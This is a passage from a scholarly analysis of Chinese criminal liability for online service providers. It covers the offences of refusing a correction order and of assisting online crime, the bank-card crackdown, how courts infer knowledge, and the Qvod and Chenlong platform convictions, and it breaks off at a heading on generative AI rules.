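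The refusal offence also gives way to heavier crimes when the same conduct fits both. The operators of the Chenlong game platform ignored orders to stop practices that let players turn game currency into cash. The court found that their conduct fitted the refusal offence, but convicted them of running a casino, which carries a heavier penalty. This leaves Article 286-1 with a narrow set of cases, in which a provider ignored a written order but was not involved enough in its users' crimes to be convicted of them.

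The clause may still have an effect despite the lack of cases, because its main use may be as a threat behind each correction order. If platforms comply because of that threat, there will be no judgments. There would also be none if regulators had simply forgotten the clause, so the lack of cases does not show which explanation is right.

### What a correction order proves

In 2015, Lei Jianbin defended the offence by arguing that a provider that refuses an order shows a guilty will. Cheng accepts much of this, because a provider that carries on after a regulator has spelled out the problem makes its intent clear. They disagree about what else the order can prove.

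According to Cheng, courts often treat the correction order as proof of nearly the whole offense. They define the duty as whatever the order demanded and refusal as any failure to comply, so the trial only compares the order with what the provider did. Cheng wants four separate findings: a duty in the underlying law, an order that reminded the provider of that duty, a refusal to do something it could have done, and a real connection between the breach and the harm. Without the first finding, what counts as a crime depends on how an official worded the order, and without the last, a provider can be held liable for harm that compliance would not have prevented.

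The natural reply is that an order gives a provider fair warning. The Cybersecurity Law is vague and technology moves quickly, so a provider may honestly not know how much security is enough. An order describes the fault and sets a date for correcting it, which gives the provider a clear chance to avoid prosecution. Cheng uses this argument against abolishing the order requirement. Cheng argues that without guidance from a regulator beforehand, providers would have to guess where the limits are, and their criminal risk would go up.

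But fair warning answers only the objection that liability would come as a surprise. Suppose a regulator orders a news site to check every reader's age by Friday, though no statute or administrative regulation requires such checks. If the site understands the order and ignores it, it has committed no crime on the wording of Article 286-1, because the article punishes the breach of a legal duty and the order did not create one. If a clear order were enough, any supervising agency could create new crimes by issuing one. Cheng's argument is stronger here, and the 2019 Interpretation supports it by requiring judges to consider the order's legal basis.

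It is harder to say whether courts neglect that step. Cheng criticizes them in general terms, without surveying judgments, and there are too few judgments for a survey to prove much. In Hu's case the regulation, the order and the conduct match, and the doubts concern the kind of duty and the harm. Cheng's criticism fits the Yuante case better, because the court had to interpret old orders broadly to cover a new scheme.

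Even if the courts have mostly behaved well, their review of correction orders matters in practice because Chinese platforms seldom appeal them. An order can therefore reach a criminal trial before any judge has examined whether it was lawful, and if the criminal court also assumes it was, no judge will ever examine the question.

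## The crime of knowingly assisting online crime

Under Article 287-2, someone who knowingly helps with other people's online crime commits the assistance offence if the circumstances are "serious", even if no regulator has warned them or ordered them to correct anything. Courts have barely used the refusal offence, but they have applied the assistance offence in tens of thousands of cases. Few of the defendants ran an online service. The typical defendant had sold, rented or lent a bank card or SIM card.

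### The help, the crime behind it and the thresholds

The article names four kinds of technical support: internet access, server hosting, network storage and communications transmission. It also names advertising and payment settlement. It therefore covers cloud hosts, advertising agencies and payment processors, and it may cover other services because both lists are open-ended. Nothing in the wording limits the offence to businesses, and courts count handing over a bank card as help with payments.

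The law treats all these kinds of help alike. Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, an article on the difficulties of applying the offence, want courts to grade help by how much the underlying crime depends on it. They put internet access and hosting at the top, because online crime cannot run without them, and would treat their providers as joint principals in the crime. Storage and payment services come next. Transmission and advertising are at the bottom, because the criminal could easily have got them elsewhere. The grading works badly for ordinary companies, because a fraudster needs a host but rarely a particular one, and can switch in an afternoon. If replaceability is the test, a mass-market hosting company belongs near the bottom.

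The help must also serve an actual crime. According to the drafters' commentary on the 2019 Interpretation, investigators have to verify that the person who received the help committed a crime. But under Article 13 of the Interpretation, a court can convict the helper even if the main offender is still at large, has not stood trial or is too young to punish.

Often investigators cannot get even that far, because the fraudsters are abroad and the victims' payments are scattered over many accounts. Article 12 therefore makes an exception for cases where it is impossible to establish whether the conduct of the people helped amounted to a crime. A court can still convict the helper if the sums involved are at least five times the normal thresholds or the consequences are especially serious. This weakens the requirement in the cases with the least evidence, because a court can accept a large flow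 of money in place of proof that the money came from crime.

The normal thresholds are also in Article 12. Any one of these makes the circumstances serious:

- helping three or more people or groups;
- handling payments of 200,000 yuan or more (about 28,000 dollars);
- providing 50,000 yuan or more through advertising or similar means;
- making an illegal gain of 10,000 yuan or more;
- helping again within two years of an administrative penalty for similar conduct;
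- helping a crime that had serious consequences;
- other serious circumstances.

In 2021 the top court, the top prosecution office and the police ministry added thresholds based on the number of cards. Buying, selling or renting out five bank cards, or 20 of other people's SIM cards, was now enough for the conduct to count as serious.

The payment threshold measures the money that passes through an account, which someone who lends out a card cannot control. A student who earns 500 yuan for lending a card can exceed it in a day. A company that serves thousands of customers could reach the threshold of three recipients without noticing. Once there is a verified crime behind the help, the thresholds exclude few cases, so separating crime from ordinary business depends mostly on the requirement of knowledge.

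The maximum penalty is three years in prison, and a court can impose short-term detention or only a fine instead. If the same conduct amounts to a heavier crime, the heavier provision applies. *涉非典型“两卡”案如何实现罚当其罪* (Sang Tao, 2023), an article in a newspaper for prosecutors, summarises minutes from 2022 on the boundaries between this offence and others. A person who only sells or rents out a card, knowing that others use networks for crime, commits the assistance offence. If that person also moves or withdraws money they know to be the proceeds of crime, or passes a face scan so that others can move or withdraw it, the charge is concealing criminal proceeds. Someone who joins a fraud gang, or works with it steadily over a long period, can be guilty of fraud.

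The boundary between assisting online crime and concealing criminal proceeds affects the sentence. In the published case of a defendant surnamed Man (满某某掩饰、隐瞒犯罪所得案), Man supplied cards to a money-laundering gang in late 2023, recruited other cardholders and sent them to withdraw cash when banks blocked their accounts. A court in Rushan, Shandong province, sentenced Man to 15 months for the assistance offence. Prosecutors objected, and the higher court changed the conviction to concealment and the sentence to 27 months.

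### Seven signs of knowledge

Helpers rarely write down that they know their customer is a fraudster. Article 11 of the 2019 Interpretation therefore lists circumstances in which a court "may" find that a helper knew, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Xie Tiantian (2026), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视*, an article on how courts establish knowledge, quotes the list in full. The helper:

1. carried on after a regulator had notified them;
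2. received a report and did not perform a legal duty to manage the service;
3. dealt at a clearly abnormal price or in a clearly abnormal way;
4. supplied programs, tools or other support made specially for breaking the law;
5. frequently used hidden internet access, encrypted communications, data destruction or false identities to evade supervision or investigation;
6. helped others to evade supervision or investigation;
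7. was in any other situation that is enough to show knowledge.

Most of these items are reasonable evidence of guilt. The item on encryption covers only frequent use to evade the authorities, so it should not apply to a company that routinely encrypts its customers' data.

The items on notices and reports matter most to platforms. Article 11, at least on its wording, does not require a regulator's notice to meet the formal requirements of a correction order. A phone call from an official might therefore help to prove knowledge under Article 287-2, even though it could never support a charge under Article 286-1. A report can come from anyone. But if a provider receives a report that one customer is running a scam, it would be a stretch to conclude that it knows about the others, whether it offers web space or a general-purpose AI model.

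The drafters read some of the items broadly. Their commentary extends the item on tools made for crime to people who trade in sets of cards or unfreeze payment accounts, because these activities serve no normal social need. They also suggested that a person who withdraws cash with cards in several people's names, and cannot explain why, should be presumed to know. This gives the defendant a duty to explain that Article 11 does not mention.

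The standard for what a defendant had to know also loosened. In a Guangdong copyright case that prosecutors published as a model for 2018, the helper and the helper's company had kept pirate game servers running, and the prosecutor argued that they knew this was criminal. In October 2019 the Supreme People's Court published four cases to accompany the Interpretation. In two of them it was enough that defendants knew their payment interfaces or bank cards *might* be used for crime. Almost any bank card might be, so if that knowledge is enough, the offence reaches people who were careless with a card, although Article 287-2 does not allow conviction for negligence.

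### The card campaign

On 10 October 2020 an inter-agency body under the State Council launched a national campaign called *duanka* ("cutting the cards") to cut off the supply of SIM cards and bank accounts to telephone fraudsters. Fraudsters need SIM cards to call victims and bank accounts to receive the money. Real-name rules prevent them from using their own, so they buy other people's. Dealers, whom the police call card merchants, collect cards from "card farmers", who open accounts in their own names and hand over the card, the linked phone number and the online banking key.

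Xie counted the published judgments for the assistance offence in a commercial legal database:

| Year | Judgments |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 |
| 2016 | 13 |
| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2019 | 194 |
| 2020 | 3,402 |
| 2021 | 23,522 |
| 2022 | 12,551 |
| 2023 | 17,110 |
| 2024 | 13,069 |

Courts issued 3,402 judgments in 2020, 741 before the campaign began and 2,661 in the remaining weeks of the year. The seven signs had been in force for almost a year by then, so the rules on knowledge did not cause the surge by themselves. Xie thinks the pressure came from the campaign, while the 2019 Interpretation and the documents that followed made convictions easier to obtain.

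These figures show the overall trend well but are unreliable as yearly totals. Courts published fewer judgments after mid-2023, so the lower figure for 2024 does not show that convictions fell. The early counts are also rough. For 2019, a narrower search by Xie in the same field returned 248 judgments, more than the 194 in the full count.

Other sources point to a much larger total. The University of Oxford's *New paper reveals industrialisation of cybercrime in China* reports that 23% of 282,000 cybercrime cases in Chinese courts between 2017 and 2021 involved the assistance charge. That is about 65,000 cases, against some 27,000 judgments in Xie's count for the same years. In the first half of 2022, prosecutors charged 64,000 people with the offence, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Supreme People's Procuratorate Prosecuted Over 60,000 for Cybercrime Aiding*. Xie found 12,551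 published judgments for all of 2022. One judgment can cover several defendants, but published judgments are probably still a small part of the total. Yu and Chen Bowen note that by 2023 the Supreme People's Court ranked the offence third by volume among all criminal cases.

The campaign's targets also shifted from dealers to individual sellers. Early in 2021 the top prosecution office published the case of two dealers who had bought 475 SIM cards from more than 150 people. Prosecutors charged the dealers but not the sellers. In June that year the same office and the education ministry published the case of Geng, who had sold nine SIM cards for 450 yuan. Prosecutors did not charge Geng, but the telecom authority in Hebei barred Geng from opening new phone lines for two years and let Geng keep only one number. But in September 2022 the Supreme People's Court presented as a model the conviction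 of a person sentenced to 22 months for selling nine bank cards.

Lower courts went further and convicted people over a single card. A defendant surnamed Xiong was sentenced to 14 months for selling one bank card with its SIM card for 500 yuan. Xie's research suggests one reason is that local police have had targets for these cases since the campaign began, and cases against individual cardholders are the easiest to make because the account is in the offender's own name.

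### What courts accepted as proof

To see how judges reasoned about knowledge, Xie searched for judgments from 2015 to July 2023 that mentioned the offence, knowledge and a defence lawyer. The search returned 18,504 judgments. Xie kept those in which the lawyer contested knowledge and the court responded to the point, which left 146, less than 1%.

Xie sorted the 146 cases by the error the courts had made. In 98 (67%), courts had stretched the seven signs to cover new situations. In 34 (23%), they had extended the offence to people with marginal roles in the chain and inferred knowledge from the result, treating the arrival of fraud money on a card as proof that the cardholder had known. In the other 14 (10%), they had weakened the knowledge requirement.

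Every contested judgment in the sample falls into one of these categories of error, so the study is useful as a catalogue of bad reasoning but cannot show how often courts assessed defendants' knowledge correctly. Xie also excluded judgments that ignored the defence's argument, and those may be the worst. Judges did sometimes insist on proof of knowledge. A court in Guangzhou pointed out that victims' statements and bank records prove the amount of a fraud but not what the cardholder knew.

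Courts found knowledge because a bank clerk had warned the defendant when the account was opened, because the defendant had signed a police notice or a bank's standard undertaking, and, in one case, because the defendant had come across videos on a short-video app about the crackdown on card trading. Such warnings show that a person knew selling cards was illegal, but not that the person knew what the buyer was doing, which Article 287-2 requires.

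In one case in the sample, a man surnamed Fan asked Chen, a relative by marriage, to open a bank card in July 2020 and let money pass through it. Seven fraud victims paid 221,695 yuan into the account. Chen told the court that this was simply a favour for a relative, and the defence argued that Chen had been embarrassed to refuse and did not know what the account was for. The court confirmed that Fan had paid Chen nothing, but it convicted Chen because fraud money had entered the account and the sum was large. It sentenced Chen to three months' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan.

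The sum was just over the 200,000 yuan threshold for payments. That threshold concerns how serious the help was, but the court also treated the money as settling what Chen knew. None of the six specific signs of knowledge obviously fitted. Chen charged nothing, so there was no abnormal price, and no regulator had warned Chen. Geng, who had sold nine cards for profit, got no criminal record.

Part of the difficulty is that the offence now covers very different people. Jing (2025), in *On the Normative Attribute of the Offence of Aiding Cyber-related Criminal Activities*, examined 1,796 judgments from 2021 to 2023 in one city in central China and found three kinds of helper: those who belonged to an organised scheme, those who possibly did, and those who showed no sign of organisation. Jing notes that scholars' worry about a "pocket" offence, one loose enough to cover anything, has grown into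 a debate about whether to abolish it. Jing would keep it and treat it as an offence of preparing for crime, with separate tests for organised and unorganised helpers. Unlike Xie's sample, Jing's was drawn from the city's ordinary cases and not selected for disputes over whether the defendant knew about the crime. However, the cases may reflect the priorities of that city's police.

### Presumption or inference

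Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the seven signs create a legal presumption or only support an inference, and the answer determines who carries the burden of proof. Under a legal presumption, once the prosecution proves one fact, the court must treat a second as proved unless the defendant disproves it. An inference is ordinary reasoning from evidence, in which the judge considers how strongly the first fact points to the second, together with everything else in the case, and may remain unconvinced.

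Suppose a small web host charges a customer three times the usual price for a server, and the customer uses it for a fake banking site. If Article 11 creates a presumption, then once the prosecution proves the abnormal price, the court must find that the host knew of the crime, even if the judge doubts it, unless the host proves otherwise. In Xie's account of the doctrine, the host must do so beyond reasonable doubt, a heavier burden than many legal systems would place on a defendant.

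If Article 11 only describes an inference, the high price is one piece of evidence. The host might explain that the customer wanted the server set up overnight. If that explanation leaves a reasonable doubt, the court must acquit, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof throughout. The distinction also matters on appeal, because misapplying a presumption is an error of law, while drawing a bad inference is an error of fact.

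The officials who drafted the Interpretation called the rule a presumption and said it would make evidence easier to collect and help stop crime early. Some scholars call it a permissive presumption, which lightens the prosecution's burden without binding the judge, while others see it as only circumstantial reasoning. The Supreme People's Court's English announcement lists situations in which knowledge "can be inferred", but a translator's choice of verb is weak evidence of whether the rule is a presumption.

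Xie, who has the better reading of the text, sides with inference mainly because Article 11 says "may", which leaves the judge a choice that a true presumption would not. Guidance issued from 2020 onwards also requires courts to consider the defendant's understanding, past experience, surroundings and dealings with the buyer, and to check the defendant's explanation. These requirements would make no sense if one sign conclusively proved knowledge. The closing words about evidence to the contrary resemble a rebuttable presumption, but they also fit an inference, since a judge should always consider contrary evidence.

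*“帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪”明知推定之风险与对策*, published in *证据科学* (2023), reaches the same conclusion by considering the position of businesses. It argues that network access and payment handling are neutral services that criminals can always abuse, and that only knowledge separates a neutral provider from a criminal one. Presuming knowledge, it argues, extends the offence to people who merely could or should have known, and so exposes ordinary information services to prosecution. It would limit the offence to definite knowledge and have judges draw inferences from the evidence in each case. Others accept less than definite knowledge. Xiao and Zhang, in *Analysis of the Recognition of “Clearly Knowing”*, sort the competing readings of the term into narrow, plain and broad.

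The other side has a serious practical argument. The work in online fraud is divided, so a helper often does not know the details and takes care not to ask. If prosecutors had to prove exactly what the helper knew, professional dealers would be among the most likely to escape conviction.

Xie answers with a case from fieldwork. A man surnamed Cai had long supplied software and technical testing to a fraud gang. Investigators found his advertisements for such tools, the gang's messages on the Telegram app, and frequent payments in the cryptocurrency Tether. This evidence was complete enough that nobody needed to rely on a presumption. The answer works well for technical suppliers, whose trade leaves records, but less well for a person who sells one card to a stranger for cash, and most cases are closer to the latter.

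Correcting the label would also achieve less than Xie hopes. Under a strict presumption, the court in Chen's case would first have had to find one of the listed signs. None was present, and the court skipped the question. Xie describes police targets and pressure to punish somebody for each fraudulent account. These explain the omission better than a confusion between two concepts in the law of evidence. To relieve the pressure, Xie also proposes administrative penalties for card farmers, such as limits on opening new accounts, with prosecution kept for organised dealers.

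### The 2025 Opinions

The authorities had begun to ease their approach before then. Guidance in 2024 allowed administrative penalties instead of criminal punishment for minors, students and people tricked or forced into taking part. The 2025 Opinions, which took effect on 28 July, narrowed the offence in three main ways.

Article 5 of the Opinions requires courts to assess knowledge cautiously and from all the circumstances. LexisNexis lists avoiding "convictions based solely on objective facts" among the document's aims. Officials who explained the Opinions complained that some courts had convicted people on the number of cards alone, without checking whether fraud money had ever reached the accounts.

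They also adjusted the 2021 card thresholds when they merged the scattered standards for card cases, and they asked for leniency towards the young. People under 35 made up over 80% of defendants and people under 25 a third, according to China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025). In one case that the court released with these figures, a vocational student in Shanghai had persuaded two others to rent out three bank cards. Prosecutors were lenient with those two, who had earned little and confessed, and the organiser received a suspended sentence of eight months.

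At the same time, the Opinions are harsher on organisers and professionals. China Daily reports that they class exploiting minors, students, elderly or disabled people as a serious circumstance, along with seven other scenarios. These include using deepfakes and other AI technology to assist online crime, and supplying technical support across borders. A police official called the scenarios "prominent problems in reality". So a provider of technical services benefits from the Opinions' caution about knowledge, but could be treated more strictly in court if its customers are abroad.

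The Opinions left Article 11 in place. They call for evidence to be weighed properly, whereas earlier documents from the same three bodies had encouraged the opposite. But they do not explicitly state that the prosecution keeps the burden of proof. A defence lawyer can now cite Article 5 against a conviction like Chen's, which is a real gain, but a judge who still believes in a presumption of knowledge can claim to have considered all the evidence.

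The leniency towards the young dates back at least to Guiding Case No. 203 from early 2024, which concerns a minor who had let other people use his or her bank cards. According to the English summary from the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), the top prosecution office, prosecutors should under this case focus on whether the young person actually knew of the underlying crime, and prefer a conditional decision not to prosecute if guilt is slight and the suspect admits it. They may also urge banks and financial regulators to fix the gaps in account management that the case exposed.

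The effect of the Opinions will be hard to measure. Courts publish fewer judgments than they used to, and prosecutions for all crimes fell by 13.9% in 2025, to about 1.4 million people, according to the draft of the top prosecutor's annual report posted on the website NPC Observer. A fall in assistance cases could be part of that wider decline.

### How few defendants were platforms

Neither Xie nor Jing reports how many defendants were platforms or technology companies, but indirect evidence suggests very few were. Xie cites research by the Supreme People's Court which found that the great majority of defendants in card cases were card farmers at the bottom of the chain, and no large platform appears in any of the cases Xie describes.

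Some defendants did provide technical help, but they were closely connected to the crime. The company in the Guangdong case ran servers for a pirated game, and Cai advertised tools for illegal trades. Sang discusses a defendant who falls between the card sellers and the technicians. He supplied fraudsters with fixed-line numbers and a service that altered the number shown to the person called. Prosecutors disagreed over whether to apply the rules for card cases or to convict such people as accomplices to fraud. All these defendants offered services that were useful mainly to criminals.

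Scholars who worry about neutral services are therefore mostly concerned with how far courts could extend the reasoning in card cases. Rui Li (2026), in *Overcriminalization in Cybercrime Governance*, supports this concern with three cases from the People's Court Case Database, an official collection, in which Li thinks courts blurred the line between neutral technical services and culpable help. Li proposes requiring actual knowledge, asking whether a neutral service really created the risk, and charging the helper as an accomplice whenever investigators can identify the underlying crime.

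The last of these would shrink the offence considerably, but it would not always mean a lighter sentence, because an accomplice to a large fraud can face far more than three years even after the reduction for accomplices. It would, however, make prosecutors prove a link to a particular crime. Deng found that courts in the early cases lacked clear standards for both the underlying crime and knowledge, and focused mainly on the help itself. The card campaign then multiplied such cases without clarifying either standard. Chinese courts have issued tens of thousands of judgments about what a person knew when handing over a card, but hardly any about what a company with millions of customers knows about one of them.

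## When a platform is convicted of its users' crime

The best-known Chinese judgment about a large platform and its users' crimes is the Qvod case. In September 2016 a court in Beijing's Haidian district sent four executives of the video company to prison for spreading obscene material for profit, rather than for either of the two special offences. The executives said that Qvod had uploaded none of the pornography, and the court convicted them without finding that Qvod had uploaded any.

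### The heavier crime comes first

If conduct that fits either special offence also fits a heavier crime, the heavier crime applies. Lawyers who follow German doctrine call this overlap ideal concurrence, meaning one act breaks several laws at once. *Boundary of criminal responsibility of internet service providers* (Chen, 2018) lists it among four issues that the Qvod case raises.

If the founder of the letter-writing firm sees that a customer is defrauding tenants and keeps the account open, the founder commits the assistance offence. If the founder also writes templates for fake listings and takes a share of the deposits, the same help counts as part of the fraud. The court then convicts the founder only of fraud, which can carry a far longer sentence if the fraud is large.

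A platform that takes part in its users' crime can also be convicted without first receiving a correction order, because the crimes of spreading obscene material and running a casino do not require one.

The rule covers only a single course of conduct. Cheng would allow separate convictions if the refusal and the later participation can be separated in time, or differ so much in kind that each causes a separate harm. A platform that ignores an order to keep logs in March and goes into business with a gambling ring in June could be guilty of both crimes.

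Cheng, following the criminal law scholar Zhou Guangquan, also wants judges to look first for something the platform did, and to consider what it failed to do only if they find nothing. A court that starts with the order the platform ignored may convict the operator only of refusal, even though the operator was running the crime.

### How Qvod's servers worked

Qvod gave away two programs, one for website owners to publish videos and a player for watching them. Viewers' computers passed films to one another peer-to-peer, so in principle Qvod did not have to store them. But the company also ran its own servers. *网络缓存的法律认定及其规制* (Wu Shenkuo and He Luting, 2019), an article on caching by a law professor and a judge from another Beijing district, quotes the trial judgment's description of these servers.

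When a website owner published a video, Qvod's central dispatch server converted the file and issued a link. When a viewer clicked the link, the player contacted the central server, which used a code in the link to find other users online who had the same file. If those users could not send the video fast enough, a second dispatch server selected a caching server close to the viewer or on the same telecom network, and had it deliver the video directly.

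Qvod had a thousand or more caching servers, and no employee picked the films on them. The system copied any video that reached a set number of clicks within a set period. At trial, the defendants said the threshold was about 50 clicks a week.

In late 2013 Qvod's chief executive, Wang Xin, instructed the technical department to stop storing whole films. The department instead split each film into 32-megabyte pieces spread over several servers, and the system reassembled them when somebody pressed play. According to the appeal ruling, Qvod did this to avoid legal risks over copyright and obscene videos.

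Police began investigating at about the same time, starting from a Beijing company that worked with Qvod. They extracted 29,841 video files from four seized caching servers, and examiners classed 21,251 of them (71%) as obscene. Four servers out of a thousand is a small sample, and the files on them don't show what Qvod's 400 million or so users watched. Wu Shenkuo and He infer that the system cached a film mainly when few users could supply it or very many wanted it, which would favour pornography and newly pirated films. The sample proves that Qvod's own machines held a great deal of pornography, but not how much of the whole service was pornographic.

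Wang fled abroad and returned in August 2014 after Interpol issued a red notice. Prosecutors brought charges in February 2015. At the trial in January 2016 all four executives denied the charge, which carried up to ten years in prison. The case caused such an argument online that China's internet regulator commented on it before the verdict, a step that *Watchdog issues rare comment on execs' porn prosecution* (Cao, 2016) describes as rare.

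The four had pleaded guilty by the time of the verdict on 13 September. Cao (2016) reported in *QVOD execs get prison in pornography case* that Wang received three and a half years and a fine of 1 million yuan (about 150,000 dollars). The others received between three years and three years and three months, with fines of 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. The court fined the company 10 million yuan, and a higher court in Beijing upheld the judgment.

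The refusal offence did not exist when the case began, but it had been in force for ten months when the court gave judgment. Cheng writes, incorrectly, that it still did not exist then. It would have been of little use to the defendants, because although Chinese law lets a defendant benefit from a lighter law that takes effect before the verdict, the obscenity charge was heavier and would have prevailed. Cheng also thinks the obscenity conviction would have been right even if the new offence had existed from the start.

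### Why the court rejected technical neutrality

The defendants argued that they had only run a new peer-to-peer technology. This is the defence of technical neutrality, which holds that a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is not criminal in itself, and that its supplier is not responsible for what each user does with it. Wu Shenkuo and He separate two strands of the idea. The first, concerning function, protects a technology as long as nobody uses it beyond its normal workings. The second, concerning responsibility, protects the person behind the technology as long as they had no criminal intent.

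The court focused mostly on intent. Wu Yangchuan, the judge responsible for the case, said the executives were well aware of the obscene files on their servers, but "they didn't intervene and indulged the spreading of the pornography". According to Wu, a technical service provider escapes punishment only if it does not know what users upload or has performed its duty to review it. Qvod also earned money from advertisements attached to the videos, so more views meant more income. One department took in 140 million yuan in 2013, although the judge did not disclose how much of Qvod's income was illegal.

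A second judge, Yang Xiaoming, explained the fairly light sentences partly by the lack of proof that the executives had deliberately spread pornography. This is consistent with a conviction for an intentional crime if the court thought that they had not wanted the pornography to spread but were indifferent to it, because indifference is enough for intent.

The court also answered the neutrality defence by pointing to Qvod's servers. The dispatch servers took part whenever somebody published, searched for or downloaded a video, and the caching servers stored and delivered films. The court therefore classed Qvod as a provider of information services, including video. Chen Xingliang, a criminal law professor at Peking University, concluded from this that Qvod could not simply rely on neutrality as a mere platform might.

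The argument about the servers is much stronger than the other one. Read literally, Judge Wu's statement would make every host a criminal unless it reviewed its users' files, because every host knows that some of its users break the law. Chen Hongbing (2019) argues in *网络服务商的刑事责任边界* that providers have no general duty to monitor what users upload. In Chen's view, civil and administrative law require them to remove illegal material after notice, and criminal liability is the exception. Chen also reports that many people questioned the Qvod judgment.

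A Japanese case decided five years earlier ended in an acquittal. Winny was a file-sharing program that people could use lawfully or to infringe copyright, and prosecutors charged its developer, who had published it online, with aiding infringement. In December 2011 Japan's Supreme Court found that the developer lacked the intent to aid a crime (Kamei 2014, *Winny 事件最高裁決定と「中立的行為」論*). Winny's developer had released a program, whereas Qvod itself stored films and sent them out day after day, and its executives knew that many were pornographic.

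Some Chinese scholars would drop neutrality as a separate defence. Wang Huawei (2020), in *中立帮助行为的解构与重建*, argues that calling help "neutral" only means it was given in the course of a job, which is no reason to acquit. Wang would weigh whether the helper created a risk, how close the help was to the crime in time and place, what the industry's norms were, and what could reasonably be expected of the helper. On these points, a company that delivers a film the moment someone asks for it has a weaker case than one that released a program years before.

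### Whether caching is an act

Scholars who accept the conviction still disagree about what Qvod did. Zhou Guangquan sees the caching as the core of the case. He argues that Qvod's system downloaded popular pornography, stored it and sped up its delivery, so the company took an active part in spreading it and the court did not need to rely on a failure to supervise.

Zhang Mingkai, another leading criminal law scholar, wrote about the case in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper the day after the verdict. In Zhang's reading, which Cheng adopts, Qvod resembled the manager of an exhibition hall. Users supplied the exhibits, but Qvod ran the place where an unlimited public could see them, so it did not matter who uploaded the files. The comparison also raises the question that Zhou's reading avoids, because a hall's manager is usually blamed for failing to remove an exhibit.

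Wu Shenkuo and He object that caching is not an act in the sense that criminal law requires. Every movement of data online involves copying, so transmission in the technical sense happens everywhere. But the crime of spreading obscene material requires a person who sets out on their own initiative to spread something. Qvod's managers chose an algorithm that responded to demand and treated all videos alike, whether legal or illegal.

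Wu Shenkuo and He mainly criticize Fan Jun, vice-president of the Haidian court, who had defended the judgment in a law journal. Fan called the caching "conscious, active conduct", partly because the servers held little besides pornography and pirated films. Wu and He compare this reasoning to finding a firm's books, which record only its illegal deals, and wrongly concluding that the firm has no other business. They accuse Fan of inferring the nature of the conduct from the effect of the system.

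This answers the statistics well but the conviction less well. A person who sets a machine to restock whatever sells best has chosen a rule rather than a product, and may not know at first what the machine sells. But once the owner learns that it mostly sells stolen goods and leaves it running, it is hard to say that the sales merely happened. Qvod's change in late 2013 strengthens the point, because the company responded to the risk from obscene videos by storing the films in fragments without removing them. Wu Shenkuo and He mention this change only in a footnote. The change shows knowledge more clearly than participation, since cutting a film into pieces does not bring it to more viewers.

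Wu Shenkuo and He think Qvod's fault was neglecting its duty to manage its network. They think a platform could check files automatically, much as courier companies, which have a legal duty to inspect parcels, now scan them without opening each one. Qvod could have compared the digital fingerprints of file segments to detect known illegal videos, even in fragments, and then blocked the links to them. Failing that, it could have required users to register under their real names. Wu and He concede that a platform's role can change if it deliberately lets a particular illegal item spread.

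### Chenlong: a game that worked as a casino

The Chenlong case, which a district court in Nanchang registered in 2018, involves the same ideas but easier facts. Chenlong's platform offered games such as five-in-a-row and a fishing game, which players paid for in game currency. Dealers known as *yinshang* ("silver merchants") bought the currency from players for real money and sold it back to them at a profit. A player could therefore buy currency, bet it on a game and sell the winnings for cash.

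The regulator ordered the platform to prevent users from advertising the dealers' trade through the personal signatures on their accounts, and to shut down a service that allowed disguised transfers of currency between accounts. The operators did not effectively do either.

At trial, the defence argued that the operators had only failed to manage network security, and that the dealers, not the platform, had exchanged the currency for money. The court found that the operators' conduct met the conditions of the refusal offence, the assistance offence and the crime of running a casino. It punished them for running a casino, the heaviest of the three, which carries up to ten years in prison in serious cases.

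Cheng thinks both defence arguments fail. Anybody who runs an online casino necessarily breaks the rules on managing a network too, so neglect does not rule out the casino offence. The correction order only affects whether the refusal offence also applies. A physical casino is a casino because the house issues chips, gathers players, organises games of chance and keeps chips and money convertible in both directions. If a platform does the same things, it does not matter who exchanges chips and money. The dealers depended on the platform's currency, accounts and transfer service, so they had less control over the gambling than the platform did.

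The casino conviction did not require the orders, but they made it much sounder. The regulator had named the service that closed the loop, and the platform could have switched it off. Qvod's caching, by contrast, also served every lawful video on the network, and ending it would have slowed them all.

### Organising a crime or failing to police it

Both convictions depended on whether the operator's own design organised the crime or the operator only failed to police it. Cheng divides this test into two parts. A court should first ask whether the service was merely a background condition of the harm or changed how it came about. It should then ask whether the same harm would have happened about as often if the service had run without the operator's arrangements. If so, the operator is an ordinary provider with ordinary duties. If the design raised the scale of the harm by an order of magnitude,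 the court should consider holding the operator liable for the underlying crime.

Chenlong clearly fails this test, because the dealers would have had nothing to trade without transferable currency. Qvod's case is less certain. People would still have found pornography without its caches, though more slowly and perhaps in smaller numbers, and neither the court nor the scholars measured the difference. A telecom company would pass, and so would a web host that rents the same server to everyone.

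A test based on design alone would cover too much, so it must also require knowledge and control. Every large platform ranks, stores or recommends what users post, and with hindsight a prosecutor can describe any of these functions as organising the crime. Cheng therefore looks for an operator that set its rules for profit, knew of the harm, could stop it and kept the system running. Where the platform played no part in the key steps of the crime, Cheng would not let a court treat its lack of care as intent. The same problem arises for people who ran AI chat services, as in the AlienChat and Yuyao cases, because a chatbot's replies always depend on its operator's design.

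Cheng also warns that courts do not always keep to this. When the harm is serious, they tend to treat flaws in handling that should have led to a fine at most as committing or aiding another crime. Judges may also construct the broken duty afterwards to fit the result. Judge Wu's public explanation of the Qvod verdict is open to this criticism, since much of it concerned the failure to review uploads.

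Gao Lei's study of the Qvod case, *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任*, offers criteria that are easier to prove. Gao would judge the peer-to-peer sharing separately from the caching. For the sharing, Gao would ask what proportion of the use was unlawful, whether the provider encouraged it, and how much preventing it would have cost. The last question helps a careful company most, because the company can show what it tried and what doing more would have cost. Gao accepts that a provider may have to answer for users who are too numerous to identify, but thinks it should be punished less than they are because its responsibility is secondary. The casino conviction in Nanchang rests on the opposite view, that the platform had more control over the crime than the people who carried it out.

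## The duties Chinese law places on AI services

The courts convicted the operators of Qvod and Chenlong of serious crimes because of how their services worked. Most AI providers are far from that position. They are more likely to fail to do what the rules require when a chatbot produces text that the law bans or a customer misuses it. The refusal offence suits such failures, but it applies only if the duty comes from a statute or an administrative regulation. Ministries and agencies have written nearly all of the many AI rules China has introduced since 2022.

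### The 2023 measures on generative AI

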